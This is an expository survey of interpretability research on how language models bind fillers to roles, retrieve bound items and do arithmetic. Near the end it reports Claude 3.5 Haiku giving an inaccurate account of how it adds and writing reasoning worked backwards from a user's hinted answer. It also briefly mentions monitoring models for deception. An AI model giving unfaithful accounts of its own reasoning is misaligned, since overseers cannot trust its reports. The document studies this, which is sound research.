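When the researchers edited only a word's own vector and not those of later tokens, replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. A word's identity seems to stay mostly at its own position, while information about its role spreads across the tokens that follow.

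### Pairs that the formula has never seen

None of these results rules out the possibility that the network stores an unrelated vector for each combination, such as *cats-as-subject*, because the formula can reproduce that scheme too. If every filler and every role has its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then each pair has its own cell in the grid, and the formula works as a lookup table in which W can assign any vector to each cell.

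McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building two encoders whose structure they knew. One used tensor products, and the other assigned an unrelated random vector to each pair of letter and position. They trained decoders to copy lists from each encoding, then fitted the formula to both encoders. It worked well on both when the fitting data included every pair. When they left some pairs out, the formula still worked on the first encoder but failed completely on the second, because the vectors for the included pairs gave no information about the missing ones.

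They then ran the same test on the networks they wanted to understand. For the list networks, for instance, they fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place and tested it on lists that did. The standard for success has to account for guessing by elimination. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs of letter and position, a formula that handles only familiar pairs could still place the other letters correctly. That leaves three letters for three places, which can be filled in six ways, so a guess succeeds one time in six. With *n* unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

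The formula beat this baseline in every list network except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters, although repeated runs varied widely in some networks. For full stops, it beat the baseline in all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. In GPT-OSS-20b, it beat the baseline on five of the six tasks.

Arithmetic was the exception, with 43% accuracy on the problems that the researchers used to tune the method, each of which had two unfamiliar pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy on the same kind of problem was 94% for the logic task and about 100% for the other four. The model may store digits partly as unrelated entries, or the researchers may have guessed the wrong roles. The test was also harder with numbers because there are only ten digits and each position was missing three of them, so the formula had few examples from which to learn how digits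 and positions combine. The arithmetic results show that the formula can imitate the model's vectors, but they don't show that the model combines reusable digits with reusable positions.

Some of the successes depended on a penalty that the researchers added to the fitting process to discourage the formula from using more dimensions than it needs, and so from becoming a lookup table. In the three models they checked, adding the penalty raised accuracy on full-stop vectors with five unfamiliar pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. This means that many versions of the formula fit the familiar pairs equally well, and that most of them would be wrong about new ones. It doesn't mean that the penalty created the structure, because no penalty could help the formula predict unrelated vectors. The researchers also set the penalty's strength using one group of withheld pairs and, in most of the experiments,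 ran the final test on another.

Other researchers have had less success carrying roles over to new words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to read from the end of a sentence whether a given noun was the doer. The classifiers were about 98% accurate on familiar pairs of nouns, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, but worse than chance on a new pair, though they had only two other pairs to learn from.

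### Probes and patches from the same formula

Unbinding and linear classification both consist only of multiplying and adding, so a classifier trained to find a sentence's subject in a vector may be learning to unbind the subject role. Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* by calculating classifiers directly from a fitted formula, with no further training. In EmbeddingGemma, a model that converts sentences into vectors, the calculated classifier identified the subject 100% of the time and an ordinary trained one 99.8% of the time. In ModernBERT, a similar model, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. The calculated classifiers for subject and object use the same set of filler vectors, so their success suggests that the models reuse word representations across roles.

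Zhang and McCoy also recreated activation patching. They gave three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and used the formula to calculate what a vector would be if the subject were *actor* instead. Patching with calculated vectors had almost exactly the same effects as patching with real ones, with correlations above 0.999. However, this match doesn't show what form the information takes. The formula had been fitted to all the words in all their roles, and a table with a separate, unrelated entry for each word in each role would give the same difference between *linguist-as-subject* and *actor-as-subject*.

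Their study also measured how much of the variation in the vectors the formula explains, which can't be inferred from success at a task. In models designed to produce sentence vectors, the formula explained at least 90% of the variation. In the final-layer full-stop vectors of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20b, it explained only 64% to 74%. The rest could be information unrelated to the words and their order, such as a guess about what comes next, or a part of the encoding that doesn't have the form of fillers and roles.

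### Exact and approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as supporting limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems. Their first reason is that the edits to GPT-OSS-20b usually worked but sometimes failed. However, an edit calculated from a slightly wrong role scheme would sometimes fail even if the model's symbols were exact.

Their second reason is that the decoders that read full stops did better on complex sentences with the formula's output than with the real vectors, although they had been trained only on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the decoder learned to rely on a noisy version of the structure in the real vectors, and that the formula then supplied a clean version.

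This is strong evidence that the structure is present, because a decoder that had learned to use something else would not be expected to do well on the formula's vectors. It is weaker evidence that the symbols are approximate. The formula starts from a correct list of the words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has lost. But the real vectors also carry other information, which an imperfect decoder might confuse with the sentence even if the model encoded every word and position exactly.

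The experiments don't follow one model through training or compare sizes within one family, so they can't show whether the exceptions become rarer as a network trains or grows. McCoy and colleagues add that the departures from exact symbols may be useful, because ordinary language is only partly regular. A system that mixes rules with looser statistical associations might handle it better than a strictly symbolic one.

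### What a good fit leaves open

The researchers wrote the role schemes themselves, using what they knew about grammar, arithmetic and Python. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program can find roles without this help, but only for a small recurrent network. McCoy and colleagues chose familiar tasks so they could be fairly sure what information was present and focus on how the model stores it. The drawback is that the tasks are narrow, with fixed sentence patterns and short expressions, and a simple program could do all of them perfectly.

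A successful scheme need not be the one the network uses. If a network recorded only each letter's position from the left, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the formula could ignore the second half of each role. Success shows that the scheme includes all the distinctions the network relies on, but it may include others. Success also doesn't show that the network uses tensor products in particular. Researchers have proposed several other ways of combining a filler and a role into a vector, and the formula can reproduce all the major ones if W has the right values. These methods all combine each filler with its role by a kind of multiplication and then add up the pairs, and the results support this shared feature rather than any one method.

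The study also doesn't explain how a network produces such vectors. Transformers have no built-in operation for tensor products, so attention heads and MLPs must compute an equivalent result another way. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow.

### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

Networks have long been bad at combining familiar parts in new ways, which they should be good at if they store reusable fillers and roles. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen studied networks that translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where *hedgehog* appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

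McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it was trained on. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors appeared to have a regular structure, so that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* came out close to *queen*. (Later studies questioned this result, but the illustration doesn't depend on it.) The program is a lookup table, and any regularity in its vectors comes from training. If the training text had never contained *queen*, the program would have had no sensible vector for it, however regular the other vectors were.

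The same could happen with pairs of fillers and roles. Suppose a network's training data includes *cats* as subject and object but *dogs* only as subject, and its vectors for these three pairs match the grids in the example. We can use the formula to calculate the missing grid for *dogs* as object, with 4 and 4 above 1 and 1. But the network was never trained to produce that vector and may produce a different one. Even if it produced the right one, later layers might not have learned to use it.

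DISCOVER's tests on unfamiliar pairs can't rule this out, because the researchers withheld those pairs from the formula, not from the network. GPT-OSS-20b has almost certainly read sentences that use each test noun as a subject and others that use it as an object. To find out how a network handles a pairing it has never seen, researchers have to control its training data, as Li and Webb did when they tied tokens to a single role.

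A network that failed on new pairings for this reason would complicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Its representations would have the reusable parts they required of a symbol system, but its abilities would still have gaps, like those of someone who had learned English from a phrase book.

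## How models keep track of which property belongs to which thing

After reading "Ann has the pie, Tim has the jam", a language model can answer "Who has the jam?" Its weights can't contain the answer, because the pairing exists only in this text. The model has to link Tim to the jam in its activations as it reads, then retrieve that link to answer the question. DISCOVER described how a model encodes fillers and roles, but not how it retrieves one of them later.

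### Pointers and cheaper methods

A symbol system could store each clause as a record with its own address:

```
record 1: owner = Ann, item = pie
record 2: owner = Tim, item = jam
```

To find who has the jam, it searches the items for *jam*, notes the address (2) and reads the owner stored there. The address works as a pointer, much like the variables that Wu and colleagues' small model tracked through its programs. The same steps work for any names and foods and for a list of any length, because each record has a discrete address that doesn't overlap with any other.

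A model could use simpler methods. It could guess from associations if its training data often mentioned people called Tim eating jam. It could give the last name before the word "jam", which works here but fails on "Ann and Tim have the jam and the pie respectively", where Ann has the jam. It could also keep an unrelated vector for each combination, such as *Tim-with-jam*, as in the *cats-as-subject* scheme.

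### Tags shared by a person and a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use something closer to the addresses. They gave Meta's LLaMA-30b short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. On their account, the model attaches one abstract tag, called a binding ID, to Alice and France, and another to Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with Bob's tag.

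They also proposed that the model attaches a tag by simple addition. The activation at "Thailand" would then be

f(Thailand) + b(2),

where f(Thailand) depends only on the country and b(2) only on its being in the second pair. This suggests a way to isolate the tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" exchanges the tags but not the countries, so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the people's tags should have the same effect, and making both exchanges at once should restore the original answers.

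The results matched all three predictions. The table shows how often the model preferred the city that the text supports:

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The last row is the most informative, because a second disruptive edit would not normally repair the damage from the first. The results are also evidence against the idea that the model uses an unrelated vector for each combination, since the difference came from averaging over many names and countries and contains almost nothing specific to Bob or Thailand.

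The tags were not specific to geography either. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and then added tags estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes and to 80% with tags from texts about favourite foods, compared with 88% with tags from the original task. In a multiple-choice task, however, another model linked each answer's letter directly to its text without a shared tag. Li and Webb later found similar tags in small networks they trained from scratch, though swapping them flipped only 44% of answers when each token had appeared in only one role during training.

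Adding a tag works only if each pair has its own vectors, because a single sum of both pairs would not show which tag belonged to which person. The sentence "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" comes close to forcing such a sum, because the model must link both people to the word "food". In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) followed this sentence with "Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other large models struggled with such questions, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. The newer models may have a better method of binding, but the study did not identify one.

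### Tags and the order of mention

A tag could be an arbitrary label, or it could mean "first pair mentioned". Feng and Steinhardt tested whether position matters by making the model process the two people's activations as if they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply looking up a place in the text. But a tag could still mean "first pair mentioned", because each activation kept its tag when its apparent position changed.

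In 2024, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found that information about the order of mention controls which property a model binds to which thing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to texts that give several facts about each person, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" followed by similar facts about Jose. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each city's name encoded two numbers, the person's place in the order of mention and the relation's place. Jose's current city, for example, is at person 2, relation 2. When plotted, the activations formed a rough grid. Moving an activation across this grid changed how strongly the model favoured that city as an answer, while similar changes in random directions had little or no effect.

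These numbers ignore content, as an address does. They can also be less reliable than addresses, which becomes clear when the list is longer.

### Three ways to find an item

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. Before it answers, the model could have gathered any of the following at the last token:

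- **Positional:** the number of the clause. The model looks in the fourth clause and finds *tea*.
- **Lexical:** the name in the question. The model looks for the clause containing *Tim* and finds *tea*.
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer itself. The model has already worked out which word it needs and uses the pointer to find that word in the text.

The need for the reflexive mechanism becomes clear with questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention heads copy information only forwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later. A search for a name marked with *tea* would therefore find nothing. Instead, the model can copy a pointer to *Tim* into the activation at "tea". When it processes the question, it retrieves this pointer and follows it back to the name.

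On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first text, at a layer where the model had gathered the information but not yet retrieved the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

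| What the copied activation contains | Where it leads in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second clause" | Joe's clause | jam |
| "Ann" | Ann's clause | ale |
| Pointer to *pie* | Pete's clause | pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim's clause | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The patched model did not answer "cod", as expected if the patch had copied a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod". The model could therefore name a food that was not in the first text, so the earlier activation must have held something other than the answer itself.

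### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine open-weight models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the position it indicated, as if the mechanism gave only an approximate position, such as somewhere around the ninth clause.

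The other two mechanisms took over in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical mechanism when it came last, as would be expected from the one-way flow of information. In the two models tested with every list length from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism grew weaker in the middle as the list got longer. Adding filler sentences to the short lists to match the length of the long ones had only a slight effect, so the number of items mattered more than the length of the text.

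A weaker positional mechanism doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong answers, because the patches make the mechanisms favor different answers, which an ordinary prompt does not do. When the researchers made the positional mechanism favor the same answer as one of the others, the smallest Gemma model consistently gave that shared answer.

Accuracy falls on long lists, however. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model could handle before its accuracy dropped below halfway between chance and its score with one pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test allowed. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. The study did not determine which retrieval mechanism fails when a model reaches its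 limit.

### Predicting the mixture

To check that three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the model's score for each item *i* in the list:

score(i) = positional(i) + lexical(i) + reflexive(i).

The positional term is a bell curve, wide or narrow, centred on the clause the positional mechanism points to. Each of the other terms adds a fixed amount to a single item. In the patching example above, suppose (with invented numbers) that the bell curve gives 1 to *ale*, 2 to *jam*, 1 to *pie* and 0.1 to *tea*, the lexical term adds 2 to *ale*, and the reflexive term adds 0.5 to *pie*. The total scores are 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.1, which convert, in the same way as logits, to probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%.

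The researchers fitted the weights and the width of the curve to the smallest Gemma model's behaviour on lists of 20, then tested the formula on held-out combinations of positions. They scored how closely its predictions matched the model's average probabilities, with 1 meaning identical. The full formula scored 0.95. A version that used only the positional mechanism and always picked exactly one item scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

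That comparison makes the positional account look worse than it is, because the score heavily penalises a confident prediction of the wrong item. With the bell curve but without the other two terms, the formula scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the answer's position in its clause. Much of the improvement therefore came from blurring the position, and the rest from adding the other mechanisms. The 0.95 also refers to averages over many patched runs, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

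### The part of the activations that can be put into words

None of these experiments tested whether the binding is in a form that the model could report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces a method for finding the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions can reproduce. For example, when a model reads buggy code, this component may show that the model has detected the bug before it writes anything.

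Developers could use the J-space to monitor a model for signs of deception. But a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and a monitor would have to tell the two apart. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom or only which concepts are present. They used groups of four sentences like these:

- The doctor treated the lawyer.
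- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

The doctor is the doer in the first two sentences and comes first in the first and third, so role and word order vary independently. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the doer from different parts of the activation at the end of the sentence, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

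| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Random part of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Almost all the information about roles was outside the J-space, which did no better than a random part of the activation. This is consistent with the evidence for binding IDs and for the three retrieval mechanisms, because those experiments edited whole activations or directions chosen for their effect on binding. A tag that means "second pair mentioned" helps the model keep track of pairs, and the model rarely needs to put it into words. In a summary of the J-space research, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that a model still used correct grammar and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked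 its J-space. Working out who treated whom in a short sentence is probably similarly automatic.

The separation is not complete, though. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT, its accuracy at naming the doer fell from 99% to 74%, but it could still tell which person matched a description of a profession. Removing random directions did almost no damage. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on the profession question also fell, so the damage may not have been specific to binding. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no such effect in any model. Perhaps Gemma-3-27B-IT uses the J-space to work out the roles at the noun and then stores the result elsewhere.

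Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by adding vectors, but these affected binding no more than control vectors did. This result is inconclusive because the edits failed a separate check of whether they were strong enough in all three models.

The classifiers' success outside the J-space also has a limitation, because a model may not use everything a classifier can read. Bogdan and Lindsey found that when Qwen3-32B read a text like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", its activations at Bob's sentence still contained the information that the previous person was tall. The model used this information to work out who came after Alice, but not to answer who was tall. To answer that, it used the information at Alice's own sentence.

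### What a mixture means for a yes-or-no answer

A model that retrieves properties in several ways could still be using symbols. A computer program can find an entry by its number in a list, by a key such as a name, or by a pointer, and all three methods are symbolic. Even the lexical mechanism, which depends on the name in the question, could follow one rule that works for any name.

The blurred positions count against exact symbols, because symbols are discrete. Feng and Steinhardt saw a similar effect with binding IDs. They could mix two tags into a new one that worked, but the model confused pairs whose tags were too similar. With two or three pairs, the tags are far enough apart to behave like separate addresses, but in the middle of a list of 20, the positions overlap. The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper, and each favours a single item. The same model can therefore look symbolic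 or not depending on the length of the list and which mechanism the experimenter edits.

This is compatible with Smolensky's limitivism, which predicts that symbolic laws will hold more exactly as the overlap between stored vectors shrinks. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism became more effective as the models got larger, the kind of trend limitivism requires. But this is one mechanism in one family, and the trend doesn't show that the positions would ever become fully distinct.

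The mixture also makes negative results harder to interpret. Patching the positional mechanism in the middle of a long list usually fails to produce the predicted answer, but the model could still be finding the items by name or by pointer. A researcher who knew only about the positional mechanism might wrongly conclude that the model had not bound the items.

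## Arithmetic inside a closed model, examined by its maker

Addition is a sharper test than binding because the symbolic method for it is known exactly, so a researcher who can look inside a model knows what to look for. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds the last digits (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5, carries 1, and adds the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The same table of single-digit sums applies to every column, so the method works for numbers of any length.

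In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Haiku is a closed model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They found that Haiku works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately, then combines the two without carrying.

### A readable copy of the model

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of Haiku's MLPs. The transcoder has 30 million units called features. A penalty during training limits the number active at any one token to about 235, which makes each feature more likely to have a meaning that a person can recognise,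 such as "a number ending in 9". The model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model.

The transcoder copies Haiku's MLPs imperfectly, and its outputs differed from theirs by about 22% on the researchers' measure. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The output then matches Haiku's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer by the same steps.

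With attention fixed, the input to each feature *t* is a simple sum:

input(t) = Σ a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. (The input tokens and the added corrections contribute in the same way.) An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows. There can be millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the ones with little influence on the answer. The researchers then group and label the remaining features by hand.

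### Two routes to 95

Features are easier to label for addition, because the researchers could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. When they had only ordinary text to go by, they thought a feature for "6 + 9" meant "the sum ends in 5".

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main kinds of route:

- **Rough size:** features for numbers of about the right size activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92".
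- **Last digit:** features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for "6 + 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it without a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle, such as "6 + 9", lookup table features. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network of this kind needs them. A feature is active when the contributions from its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a feature took the two numbers directly as input and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the contributions of these four numbers would exceed twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of these sums must also activate the feature, although neither equals 5. A single step therefore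 cannot produce a feature for "the sum is 5", and the network needs an intermediate layer that responds to narrower combinations. Because some such step had to exist, the more informative finding is that Haiku splits the problem into size and last digit.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their original values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit route but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features on the two numbers did not disrupt the last-digit route. Suppressing "6 + 9" spread Haiku's guesses over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the estimate remained.

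These results are good evidence that the two routes are largely separate, but weaker evidence about the details. The 98 looks as if Haiku had added 9 to itself, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the digits. They also usually tried each change over several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a success more likely.

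### The model's explanation of its method

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. This is partly true, since Haiku does use a memorised sum for 6 + 9. But the graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before, with a rough estimate instead of a carry.

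Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through a separate process that those explanations don't describe. Someone who can only prompt a closed model might ask it whether it uses symbols, but Haiku's answer would have led them to the wrong conclusion.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can mislead too. In one problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. When the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 by hand, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 ÷ 5. Changing the user's answer changed the reasoning to fit. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.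 This last comparison needs no access to activations, so outsiders could use it on other closed models.

### Heuristics and a helix

Two studies of addition in open-weight models, both by researchers outside the companies, seem to disagree. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that they use an algorithm called the Clock. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

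Nikankin and colleagues examined individual MLP neurons. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others are active because of patterns such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logit of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of these matched a pattern the researchers could name. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the model answered wrongly, it still had enough relevant neurons, but their combined effect on the right answer's logit was slightly weaker on average.

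Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number *a* is approximately

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix C that turns these nine values into a vector of the model's size. With a single period, this would trace out a helix as *a* increases. Each period works like the dial of a clock, and adding two numbers means turning each dial by both amounts:

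| Numbers on the dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | After both turns | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it precisely. The smaller dials help to rule out 94 and 96.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with vectors calculated from the formula. For one of the numbers being added, the calculated vectors had 86% of the effect of the real ones. At some layers, the nine-value formula for the sum did better than a general-purpose summary three times its size. But the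 researchers couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

The two accounts overlap. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum is even counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of the two-position dial in the other. Ameisen and colleagues found both descriptions useful for Haiku. Its rough-size and last-digit routes resemble coarse and fine versions of the Clock, but it also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, which do not fit on any dial. The researchers call Haiku's method a "graph of heuristics" because its simple rules feed into one another in a definite order.

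### The same adder for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) fills in part of the missing step. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could have moved six places around it.

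The researchers showed this by patching between tasks. When they copied activations from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never gave a month. Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the patches from failed questions into sums, the result showed that it had added correctly (here to 30) and gone wrong when converting the sum to a month. A behavioural test would have counted these as failures of addition.

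In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that match the dials, and turning off the two for odd and even sums made the model more likely to give a neighbouring number. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 take the starting point from one reading and the amount to add from the other. This could plausibly produce the products that the cosine formula requires, though in plain addition both readings respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

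Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found a small set of neurons that all three formats use. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one mechanism, which sometimes receives the wrong activations. But they patched the later layers, where the answer is already forming, so the patch may have supplied the answer itself. The result is stronger evidence that the final layers read the answer the same way in every format.

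### Whether a lookup table counts as symbolic

The best argument for calling Haiku's method symbolic starts with column addition, which also depends on a table. People look up 6 + 9 rather than work it out from first principles each time, but they are still following a rule that applies whatever the numbers count. Haiku's "6 + 9" feature also applies whatever the numbers count. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a list of costs that rose by a fixed amount.

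The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which is 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", Haiku changed the year to 1998. A symbol system should respond this way when one entry replaces another. Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 lead to 27, although on their own they would favour 9.

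The case against calling this method symbolic is that a symbolic method is more than a table. Column addition is general because it carries and reuses one table in every column, and the graph for 36 + 59 shows neither. The rough-size route doesn't use discrete units, since "near 92" shades into "near 93". It would also be hard to extend, because an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is easy for 95 but demanding for 95,000, so longer numbers would need extra routes for the digits in between. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested made more mistakes with larger numbers, even below 100. DISCOVER's weak result for arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b also fits this view.

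The two cases partly concern different routes. The last-digit route fits the usual definition of a symbol fairly well, because its entries are discrete and the *Polymer* experiment shows that one can stand in for another, but the rough-size route does not. Whether the whole mechanism counts as symbolic depends largely on how widely the table is reused. One test would be to have the model add 61 and 92, where the 6 and the 9 are tens digits, and check whether the "6 + 9" feature contributes. If it does, and swapping it changes the tens digit correctly, the model has something much closer to column addition. The test needs care in models that read a number like 61 as a single token, because they never receive its digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues similarly note that their own results might not hold for models that read one digit at a time.

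### What outsiders can check

Anthropic gave only its own staff access to the internals of Haiku, a closed model. Outsiders with access to Haiku could ask it for 36 + 59, ask how it got the answer, and vary the hint in the cosine problem, but they couldn't train a transcoder on its activations or suppress a feature.

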